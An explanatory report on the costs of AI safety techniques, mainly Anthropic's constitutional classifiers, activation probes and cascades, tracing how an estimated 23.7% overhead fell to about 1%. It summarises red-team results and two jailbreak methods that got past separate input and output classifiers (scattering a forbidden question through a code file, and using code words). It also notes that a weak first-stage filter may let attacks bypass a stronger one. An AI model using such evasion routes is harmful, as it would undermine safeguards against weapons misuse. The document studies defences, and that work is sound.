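# Untested cost assumptions behind the choice of AI safety techniques

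## What is a cost assumption, and what would count as testing it?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, want to stop users from extracting dangerous information, notice when a model misbehaves, and train it to behave as intended. There is more than one technique for each of these jobs, and every technique has a cost, whether in computing, waiting time, paid human judgement or the patience of users whose harmless requests it blocks. Developers often have to choose a technique before anyone has measured these costs. A cost assumption is a belief about what a technique costs, held without that measurement, that may influence whether developers adopt the technique, redesign it or leave it alone.

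The extra cost is usually called the alignment tax. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines it as the added cost of making sure that an AI system is aligned (that it behaves as its makers intend) compared with building an unaligned one. This cost includes developer time, computing and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to so high that alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness. The researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between developers being willing to pay the tax and researchers working to lower it. Both approaches require some idea of how large the tax is.

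### The techniques

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One classifier reads what the user sends to the guarded model, which is the model that users talk to. The other scores the guarded model's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and cuts the answer off if the score crosses a threshold. The classifiers are also language models, and they have to read everything the guarded model reads or writes, so they add to the computing bill. They also make mistakes, including false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request.

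An activation probe does a similar job with much less computation. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so the only added computation is the probe itself. By contrast, having a second, comparably capable model monitor every exchange could double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper also combines the two methods in a cascade, where the probe checks all traffic and passes only the uncertain cases to a language model.

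Interpretability is the wider attempt to explain a network's behaviour by studying its internal parts. A probe also uses those parts, but it doesn't explain anything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) judged that interpretability would need further research breakthroughs before it gave reliable, practical tools for oversight. They recommended more investment in chain-of-thought monitoring, which is possible because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, usually a second model, reads that reasoning and flags signs of bad intent. Keeping the reasoning readable may have its own cost, which Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the "monitorability tax" in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

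Training from human feedback is the most familiar of these safety techniques. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead of people. In debate, two models argue opposing answers before a weaker judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that the argument will break a complex question into simpler claims that the judge can assess directly.

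These techniques do not all serve the same purpose, and developers pay for them at different times. They pay for human comparisons mostly before release, and for a classifier every time somebody uses the product.

### Taxes and competitors

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following models, splits the alignment tax into three parts. One is the performance tax, which is the ability an aligned model loses on some task compared with its unaligned version. Leike proposes to measure this loss in compute. If the aligned model needs T% more compute per answer to match the unaligned version, the tax is T%. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one therefore has a tax of 100%. Leike also gives the example of a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and calculates a tax of 40%. That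 is right if the model writes the four answers in addition to a first attempt that is discarded. If the first attempt counts as one of the four, the tax is only 30%. Even this simplified figure depends on a condition that someone quoting it would probably leave out.

A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing and pay for human feedback. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human feedback, Leike's "pretty rough" guess was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. He thought most of this would not grow with the size of the model. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3, OpenAI took about nine months to collect prompts, demonstrations and comparisons, train on them and evaluate the result. Later, with data and code to reuse, it could do this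 within three months.

How much a tax matters depends on what the system is for. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. A company might instead use AI to do alignment research for its next model. If that research would cost 1% of the model's development budget without a tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the share to 11%, which the company could well decide to pay.

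Kokotajlo (2020) drew similar distinctions earlier, in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, to compare a system with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if it can exist as soon as they do, or not much later. In a race where the first system past some threshold wins everything, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. In an economy that AI transforms over decades, the 100 days hardly matter, and price and performance decide which system succeeds.

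Leike compares an aligned model with the same model unaligned, while Kokotajlo compares it with whatever other people are building. A tax that every developer accepts puts none of them at a disadvantage. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) applies this to readable reasoning, arguing that most leading developers seem to value it but that each may hesitate to accept the cost without some assurance that competitors will do the same. A belief about what a technique costs therefore often includes a belief about what costs rivals will accept.

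Some researchers use the same terms much more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. By that definition, a company could spend a year and a large budget on safety training and report a tax of zero. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses "safety cost" for a different quantity, the usefulness that a model loses on harmless requests.

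### Units, and what the percentage is a percentage of

People state the cost of a safeguard in arithmetic operations, money, delay, human labels, staff time or false refusals. Research on debate also counts the questions that the judge has to answer. None of these units converts cleanly into the others. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared neural networks using purely technical units, namely operation count, number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network) and speed, and found that even then the ranking could reverse with the choice of unit. An author who reports only the most flattering unit can mislead readers without meaning to. Speed can mean either throughput or latency. A system that processes a batch of 100 items in one second has a throughput of 100 items per second, but its latency is one second because each item takes that long to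 come back. A safeguard's throughput determines how much hardware the developer needs, and its latency determines how long the user waits.

Operation counts are popular because anyone can work them out from a network's design, but they ignore how much of the arithmetic the hardware can do in parallel. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated an older experiment on a newer graphics processor and confirmed that layers with equal operation counts can take different times to run. They also saw jumps and oscillations that the older study's correction formula did not capture. They tested only convolutional layers, which are typical of image-recognition networks, so their results suggest, but do not show, that operation counts are also a poor guide to running time for language models.

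The most common way to state a safeguard's running cost is its overhead, meaning the extra cost as a share of the cost of running the guarded model. For example, a hypothetical classifier that costs $2 per thousand conversations has an overhead of 20% on a model that costs $10 per thousand conversations, but only 4% on a model that costs $50. If the $10 model drops to $5, the overhead doubles to 40%, even though the classifier still costs $2. An overhead figure therefore means little without the name, or at least the price, of the guarded model.

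Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several generations of Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Because the generations guarded different Claude models, they set the older safeguard's compute use at 100% and stated the others relative to it. This is sensible, but the resulting percentages are not overheads and do not belong in the same column as overhead figures.

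The rate of false refusals also depends on which questions are counted. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points across ordinary traffic, with a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry. The small average may therefore understate the effect on users such as chemistry students.

### A ladder of evidence

Two cost figures can look equally precise but rest on very different evidence. The kinds of evidence can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest.

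1. **Guess.** Somebody with relevant experience names a figure. Leike's 5 to 20% is a guess, and honestly labelled as one.
2. **Operation count.** Somebody works out the arithmetic from the design. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a simple probe reading every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. It needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. They concluded that the probe's marginal cost is "effectively zero".
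3. **List-price estimate.** Somebody counts the tokens that a safeguard would read and write and multiplies by published prices. The 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues gave for constitutional classifiers is a figure of this kind. A list price need not track what the hardware costs the company that owns it.
4. **Laboratory benchmark.** Engineers run the safeguard on real hardware under an artificial load. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, served a model on four graphics processors to as many as 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until a probe had scored it.
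5. **Shadow deployment.** The developer runs the safeguard on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues did so with a cascade guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of requests.
6. **Production report.** The developer publishes what the safeguard costs while it is blocking real requests for real users.

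The benchmark by Alfano and colleagues shows why measuring a running system is more informative than counting operations. Their probe, like the simpler one in the operation count, requires very little arithmetic. With 64 users, running it on one of the four processors that served the model cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token by 34%, from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per processor dropped by about 20% because five processors were then doing roughly the work of four. The probe's overhead therefore depends on where it runs and on whether the reader cares about total output, output per processor or waiting time.

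The evidence for a safeguard can also be on different rungs for different costs. A shadow deployment gives good evidence of how often a system would refuse, but none of how users react, because it never interrupts them. Deployment alone doesn't make a cost figure a production report. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini, but their best-known cost figure, that a cascade costs about one-fiftieth as much as using the language model alone, comes from test datasets. A drawback of the higher rungs is that their results depend on particular hardware and software, while an operation count means the same thing everywhere.

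### Did the belief steer the choice?

A developer can hold a belief about cost and still decide on other grounds, such as accuracy or a lack of staff. The best evidence that cost mattered is the developer's own statement. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, wrote that the computing overhead and refusal rate of the company's earlier classifiers "limited the deployment viability of their system". This is about as direct as published statements get, but it doesn't show whether overhead or refusals mattered more. The paper also presents a cheaper replacement, so they had some reason to emphasize the old version's expense.

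A design change that the developer explains by cost is somewhat weaker evidence. Sharma and colleagues built their improved classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they used for their prototype, and gave lower overhead as the reason. This shows that cost affected how they built the safeguard, but not whether cost ever made them reconsider using it at all.

Often the only evidence that a cost assumption influenced a decision is timing. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Davies and Bearman note press reports of a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Perhaps the company judged readable reasoning too expensive to keep. The timing fits that explanation and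 several others, so a claim of influence based on timing alone is still an inference.

### Four outcomes

A cost assumption is tested when someone publishes evidence that could have contradicted it. The evidence must come from a higher rung of the ladder than the assumption did, use the same unit, and concern a comparable guarded model. The test corrects the assumption downward if the cost is clearly lower than people believed, corrects it upward if the cost is clearly higher, and confirms it if the new figure is close enough to the old one to lead to the same choice.

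A cost estimate may be corrected downward for two reasons. The original estimate may have been too high, or engineers may have redesigned the technique. In the second case, the estimate could have been accurate for the old design, and the mistake, if anyone made one, was expecting the cost to stay the same.

The fourth outcome is that the assumption was never measured, because no evidence from a higher rung exists. For example, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of questions put to the judge grows only logarithmically (very slowly) as problems get bigger. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper lists as an open problem whether debates between actual language models behave the same way.

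## Where did the 23.7% cost of constitutional classifiers come from?

The 23.7% is an estimate for the second of two systems that Sharma and colleagues describe. That system used a smaller model, covered only chemical weapons and, in the paper, faced only automated attacks. Human attackers spent thousands of hours trying to break the first system, a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests to be usable.

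### From Sonnet to Haiku

The researchers designed both systems to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a field. Their main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A novice would need a long series of detailed, correct answers to make one, so a safeguard can prevent much of the harm even if it lets an occasional answer through.

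The input classifier generates a single token as its verdict. The output classifier generates no tokens, because an extra layer turns its internal state into a score. This affects the estimated cost, since companies that sell access to language models charge separately for input tokens and generated tokens.

In the prototype, both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. The researchers invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417, hence the "over 3,000 hours" in the abstract). They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

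The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had put robustness first when they designed it and set its thresholds, so a classifier of this size could have a lower refusal rate. Anthropic said in its announcement of the paper that the prototype also took a lot of computing to run, but didn't give a figure.

In the second system, switching to Claude 3.5 Haiku reduced the overhead. Sharma and colleagues reduced false refusals separately, mainly by using a longer list of harmless topics, new thresholds and more varied training data.

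A smaller classifier uses less computing, but it can miss more attacks or refuse more harmless questions unless better training compensates. When the researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at a given rate of false refusals. The larger ones also generally refused fewer harmless chemistry questions at a given level of robustness.

The researchers trained one version of Haiku to cover the same weapons as the prototype and tested it on a sample of the attackers' prompts. It let through fewer of them than the prototype, which had let through 0.5%, and it refused only about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The comparison probably favors the newer system, though, because the attackers had tailored their prompts to the prototype.

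The chemical-weapons version, which has the 23.7% overhead, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic's announcement describes as not statistically significant. The low rate was partly by design, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals on public test sets below fixed limits. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point on a collection of longer chatbot conversations.

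The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Human attackers did better against a version that covered chemical weapons, which Anthropic invited the public to attack in February 2025. After about 3,700 hours of attempts by the 339 people who got past the first question, one entry had succeeded with a universal jailbreak.

### Rebuilding the figure

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers estimated the overhead from a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, in which the user's side averaged 19,322.88 tokens and the model's answer averaged 607.22. They counted the tokens that each classifier would read and write, then multiplied by the prices Anthropic charges outside customers.

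The appendix does not list those prices, but they are public. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The upgraded version that the classifiers guarded kept the same price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Claude 3.5 Haiku has cost $0.80 and $4 since December 2024, when the company lowered the price in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). For a thousand average exchanges, this gives:

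- **Guarded model:** $57.97 to read the inputs and $9.11 to write the answers, or $67.08 in total.
- **Input classifier:** $15.46 to read the same inputs. This includes less than one cent for writing a thousand one-token verdicts.
- **Output classifier:** $0.49 to read the answers.

The two classifiers together cost $15.95, which is 23.78% of $67.08. That rounds to 23.8% rather than 23.7%, perhaps because someone truncated the figure instead of rounding it. The match is close enough that the researchers almost certainly used these prices.

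About 97% of the classifiers' compute overhead comes from processing what users send. An average exchange has more than 30 input tokens for every output token, presumably because each new message is sent with the earlier conversation and any attached documents. The classifier that checks the answers adds only 0.7 percentage points.

The 23.7% figure therefore depends on how people use the product. With the same classifiers and prices, a hypothetical exchange of 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens would have an overhead of about 9%. But a moderate error in the sampled average input length would hardly change the figure. If the average input were half as long, the overhead would still be 21.6%.

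### The same classifier at three prices

The price of Haiku makes a much bigger difference, and it changed twice in the six weeks after Anthropic announced the model. In October 2024 The Decoder reported Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about as much as its predecessor, Claude 3 Haiku. *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), lists the older model's price as $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.25 per million written. When the new model went on sale in November, Anthropic charged four times as much, and Willison quotes its explanation that the new price was meant to "reflect its increase in intelligence". In December the company cut the price by a fifth and began selling a faster version, running on Amazon's chips, at the November price.

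The table applies the appendix's method to each of these prices and to classifiers based on Sonnet. The guarded model in every row is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, priced at $3 and $15.

| Classifiers | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Estimated overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Haiku, at the price suggested in October 2024 | $0.25 / $1.25 | 7.4% |
| Trained Haiku, at the November 2024 price | $1 / $5 | 29.7% |
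| Trained Haiku, at the December 2024 price | $0.80 / $4 | 23.8% |
| Trained Sonnet, as in the prototype | $3 / $15 | 89.2% |
| Prompted Sonnet, one-token verdict | $3 / $15 | 89.2% |
| Prompted Sonnet, with written reasoning | $3 / $15 | 99.9% |

The classifiers do exactly the same computation in the first three rows, yet the highest estimate is four times the lowest. If the researchers had calculated the overhead in November, the figure in the abstract would probably have been about 30%.

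The saving from replacing Sonnet with Haiku is similarly uncertain. By this method, the overhead falls from about 89% to about 24% only because Sonnet's list prices are 3.75 times Haiku's. Haiku is surely cheaper to run, but Anthropic has raised a model's price because the model turned out to be more capable than expected. Its prices therefore don't depend on computing cost alone, and the real saving could be larger or smaller.

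The last two rows are "prompted" classifiers, which are ordinary chat models given written instructions instead of special training for the task. Sharma and colleagues compared their own classifiers with these and found that theirs had the lowest overhead of all the safeguards they tested, which agrees with the table. But the classifiers differed in both training and model size, since the prompted ones used Sonnet and the trained ones used the smaller Haiku. In the table, a trained Sonnet classifier costs practically the same as a prompted Sonnet classifier that gives a one-token verdict, so nearly all of the saving comes from the smaller model. Training helped indirectly, by making the smaller model better than a prompted Sonnet at catching jailbreaks.

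### What the estimate assumes

The researchers assumed that the system caches the fixed instructions around each classified text, processing them once and reusing the result. A prompted classifier with 32 worked examples in its instructions therefore has the same estimated cost as one with none. The researchers also assumed efficient code.

Another simplification was to price the output classifier as though it read each answer all at once after the guarded model had finished. In use, the classifier scores each token as it appears. Processing one token at a time usually uses hardware less efficiently, which is one reason providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. Pricing the tokens the output classifier reads at Haiku's output rate, a pessimistic correction, raises the overhead only to 26.7%. Using a different month's price list changes the overhead more than this correction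 does.

The estimate also covers only running the classifiers. It leaves out the computing used to generate their training examples and train them, the researchers' time, and the bounties, which came to $95,000 for the prototype and $55,000 for the public demonstration. In Leike's terms, these are development taxes, and a company with enough users can spread them so that each user's share is small.

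The 23.7% is roughly how much running two Haiku classifiers over Claude.ai's traffic would have added to an outside customer's Sonnet bill at December 2024 list prices. This was a sensible way to compare designs before deploying any of them, and Sharma and colleagues called it an estimate and explained their method. The figure does not show how many extra processors Anthropic would have needed.

The 23.7% figure also does not describe the classifiers Anthropic later deployed. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with constitutional classifiers running. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that these classifiers were smaller than the ones the public had attacked in February, and that the company had set a lower target for false refusals. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports only "moderate compute overhead",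 based on tests before release. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later put the production classifiers at close to 5% of total inference costs (the cost of running the models) for some models. A redesign has since brought the estimated overhead down to about 1%.

### Did cost keep the classifiers narrow?

The classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 initially covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. The company was considering whether to add some of the other CBRN threats.

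Anthropic said its reason was the threat it considered most serious. Its policy calls for stronger protections (AI Safety Level 3) once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. It took the policy to mean that it should identify the most likely routes to such harm, with advice from biosecurity experts, and put serious obstacles in the way. Anthropic described the resulting limits as "consistent with our underlying threat models".

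Saving compute would be an odd reason to leave topics out. The method in the appendix gives a classifier the same compute overhead whether it screens for one kind of weapon or four, because the classifier reads the same tokens either way. Broader coverage would add compute only if it required a larger classifier or an additional one.

False refusals are a more plausible constraint. The Haiku version that covered the prototype's full range of weapons refused 1.74% of traffic, while the version for chemical weapons alone added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The systems also differed in other ways, and the figures measure slightly different things, so scope may explain only part of the gap.

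False refusals affected specialists more than the average user. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam, but 26% of those in a graduate-level set. In work for the May release, Anthropic found that retraining a classifier against newly discovered jailbreaks raised false refusals on graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Covering more fields would create the same problem for the scientists in each one. Anthropic arranged exemptions for customers it had vetted, but it doesn't give false refusals as the reason for the narrow scope in any of these documents.

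Anthropic discusses cost more generally in the safeguards report, where it does not interpret its policy as requiring "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose costs would be out of proportion to their benefits. That passage is about how complete the protection had to be, and it does not specify whether the costs are computing, refusals or staff time. Anthropic also mentions that narrow classifiers have a safety advantage because they give fewer legitimate users a reason to look for jailbreaks.

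There is better evidence that limits on computation restricted how powerful the classifiers were. Anthropic also runs monitors that review conversations afterwards, which it says can outperform the real-time classifiers because they can take longer and use more computation. It lists "more sophisticated and resource-intensive" classifiers among the measures it might take if jailbreaks became too common. Together with the earlier switch from Sonnet to Haiku, this suggests that cost influenced the size of the classifiers, while the choice of subject followed from the company's view of the threat. That is the company's own account, in a report it redacted before publication, and false refusals may have mattered more than it said.

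Amodei's later essay is consistent with this account. He writes that he has focused less on cyberattacks than on biology because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders may have a better chance of keeping up. He also acknowledges that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's profit margins, but the company kept them.

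## How did the cost of constitutional classifiers fall to about 1%?

Anthropic's researchers reduced the compute overhead mainly by running the compute-heavy classifier on only a small share of conversations, selected by a probe. Newer models and better engineering also helped. But part of the drop from 23.7% to about 1% may not reflect less computation, because the two percentages refer to different guarded models.

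### Reusing the guarded model's work

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to avoid processing every prompt twice. One is a probe. The other is a retrained copy of the guarded model's final layers, sometimes only the last one, that judges whether a prompt is harmful. Each layer of a language model works on the output of the layer before it, so the copy can start from the output of the guarded model's earlier layers, which have to run anyway.

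The researchers trained these classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers of several sizes. The harmful part of the test set contained about 4,000 disguised questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers. On this test, a single retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier whose overhead was about 25%. Retraining more layers, up to 16, did not clearly improve the results.

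The best low-compute probe did about as well as a separate classifier that adds 2% overhead. Its performance depended on how it combined its scores for individual tokens. Averaging them over the whole prompt worked badly, because a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average of a long text. The researchers got better results with a moving average, which gives the most weight to the latest tokens, and used its highest value anywhere in the prompt. They put the overhead of this probe at 0.1% and that of the retrained layer at 4.25%, but these figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential.

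The researchers also tried cascades, and calculated their cost with a simple formula:

total cost = first stage + f × second stage

Here f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage sends to the second. The formula leaves out harmful prompts because they are a negligible share of ordinary traffic. Suppose the first stage is the probe, with an overhead of 0.1%, and the second is a classifier as large as the guarded model, with an overhead of 100%. If the probe sends 5% of prompts to the classifier, the total overhead is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.1%. The classifier accounts for 5 of those 5.1 percentage points, so a better probe would reduce the total most by sending it fewer prompts.

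The best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as their second stage alone, with no significant loss of accuracy. That second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model, so a tenfold saving reduces the overhead from 100% to 10%. The 25% classifier costs only two and a half times as much as that. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind later wrote that the cascade did not cost significantly more than the probe, but by the original study's illustrative figures, a cascade with a 10% overhead costs a hundred times as much as the probe.

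A more serious limitation, which the researchers stated prominently, was that the attacks in the test set came from people trying to beat other classifiers, guarding other models. Nobody had attacked the new ones directly. A cascade may be especially vulnerable to a direct attack, because a prompt that the weak first stage classifies as harmless never reaches the strong second stage. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that someone would have to test this before real-world deployment.

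### A classifier that reads both sides

The next change increased the compute the safeguard needed. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two ways around the existing classifiers. An attacker could split a forbidden question into pieces scattered through a code file, then ask the model to assemble and answer it. An attacker could also have the model answer in code words, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". These methods worked because one classifier checked only the input and the other only the output, so neither could connect the two.

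The researchers replaced both with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the guarded model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. They didn't need to train it specially, because their existing input classifier worked well in this role.

They then built two systems that used less compute and had human attackers test all four. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

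| System | Guarded model | Relative compute | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade led by a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

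The system in the top row resembles the one with the 23.7% overhead. Its input classifier is also a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its output classifier is a smaller internal model.

The exchange classifier costs 50% more because a Haiku-sized model now checks the answers too. This increase is surprising because checking the answers made up only about 3% of the classifiers' cost in the earlier list-price estimate. If checking the prompts costs the same in both systems, checking the answers must make up at least a third of the exchange classifier's cost. Scoring an answer while the model writes it may cost much more than estimated from list prices, or the answers may have become longer relative to the prompts. In either case, the 23.7% may have been too low for a system that checks answers as they appear.

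### The cascade of two classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues said they looked for savings because the exchange classifier had raised the cost. They put a small classifier in front of a larger one made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier is about a third of the larger one's size and cost. It checks all traffic and passes on about 10%. Because it never refuses requests, it can flag many harmless conversations without blocking them.

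Under the formula, this cascade costs 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.433 times as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 0.333 of that, which is the 77% the paper reports. So after this change, most of the money was spent screening conversations that were almost all harmless.

The paper's separate savings don't quite multiply to the total. It reports that the larger classifier costs a third as much as the old exchange classifier, which would reduce the relative cost from 150 to 50. Multiplying 50 by 0.433 gives 21.7, a 6.9-fold reduction from 150, but the table lists 27.8, a 5.4-fold reduction. The paper does not explain the difference. Dividing 27.8 by 0.433 implies that the larger classifier would cost about 64 if it read everything, a 2.3-fold reduction from the exchange classifier instead of the reported threefold one.

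### A probe in front

The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe. The paper's experiments showed how to train such a probe to judge a conversation while it is still going on. Each training example has one label for the whole conversation, even though a harmful conversation often starts harmlessly, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag harmless openings. To prevent this, the researchers gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger it.

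On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe beat the small classifier and nearly matched the one made from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Alfano and colleagues name accuracy as one obstacle to wider use of probes, and say that developers often pair them with a language model for this reason. Anthropic's system pairs its probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines their scores for each escalated conversation, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

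This system escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in the month-long shadow deployment. If running the larger classifier on all traffic would cost 64, running it on 5.5% would cost 3.5. The table gives the same figure, with nothing added for the probe. This suggests that the 2.3-fold saving is more accurate than the stated threefold saving.

The saving was smaller on real traffic in the shadow deployment than in the laboratory. On the researchers' own dataset, a probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together were more robust than the classifier alone at a hundredth of the cost, which requires the probe to escalate only about 1% of conversations. In the shadow deployment it escalated 5.5%, which cuts the cost by a factor of about 18. That is still a large saving, and Anthropic may have chosen to escalate more conversations than necessary to be on the safe side.

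### Did the cheaper system stay as robust?

The last system has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. In direct testing, which the 2025 study lacked, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. They had found four against the separate classifiers and one against the exchange classifier.

But these rates are based on very few discoveries. If the probe-led cascade were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, attackers would find an average of 1.75 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would have an almost 50% chance of finding one or none. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the cheapest system is better than the exchange classifier. There is somewhat better evidence that the three newer designs as a group improved on the old one, since attackers found 8 vulnerabilities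 in 993,000 queries against the newer designs and 13 in 695,000 against the old one.

The researchers also changed the test before running it on the two cascades. They replaced half of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and gave the attackers sample questions with marking schemes. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which would make the comparison unfair to the cascades. However, experts working outside the bounty program, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers.

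### Ideas, newer models and engineering

The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the savings. The table below gives ranges because there is disagreement over whether the old classifier costs 2.3 or three times as much as the newer large one.

| Change | Relative compute | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier replaces separate classifiers | 100 to 150 | None (50% more expensive) |
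| Newer model and better engineering | 150 to 50–64 | 2.3–3 times |
| Small classifier screens traffic for the large one | 50–64 to 27.8 | 1.8–2.3 times |
| Probe replaces the small classifier | 27.8 to 6.4 | 4.3 times |
| Probe escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% | 6.4 to 3.5 | 1.8 times |

Most of the saving came from changes to the design. Together, the last three rows reduce the cost by a factor of 14 to 18, compared with at most three for newer models and engineering. The paper attributes that smaller reduction to better software for running the classifiers and to changes in the newer models' architecture. It doesn't separate the two, so it's impossible to tell how much Anthropic would have saved by waiting for a better Haiku.

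Not all of these ideas were new. Kramár and colleagues trace cascades back to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which quickly rejected most of its input and used heavier computation only for ambiguous cases. Anthropic added evidence that a cascade starting with a probe could withstand attacks by people paid to break it.

The paper's best-known figure is a 40-fold reduction in cost compared with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four systems. Cunningham and colleagues kept this figure in the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Compared with the earlier, separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.

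### One percent of what?

The 1% figure comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which says that the new system adds "roughly 1% compute overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The same post says that the first generation increased compute costs by 23.7%, but doesn't mention that this was an estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reader could easily conclude that the safeguard's compute overhead had fallen by a factor of 24.

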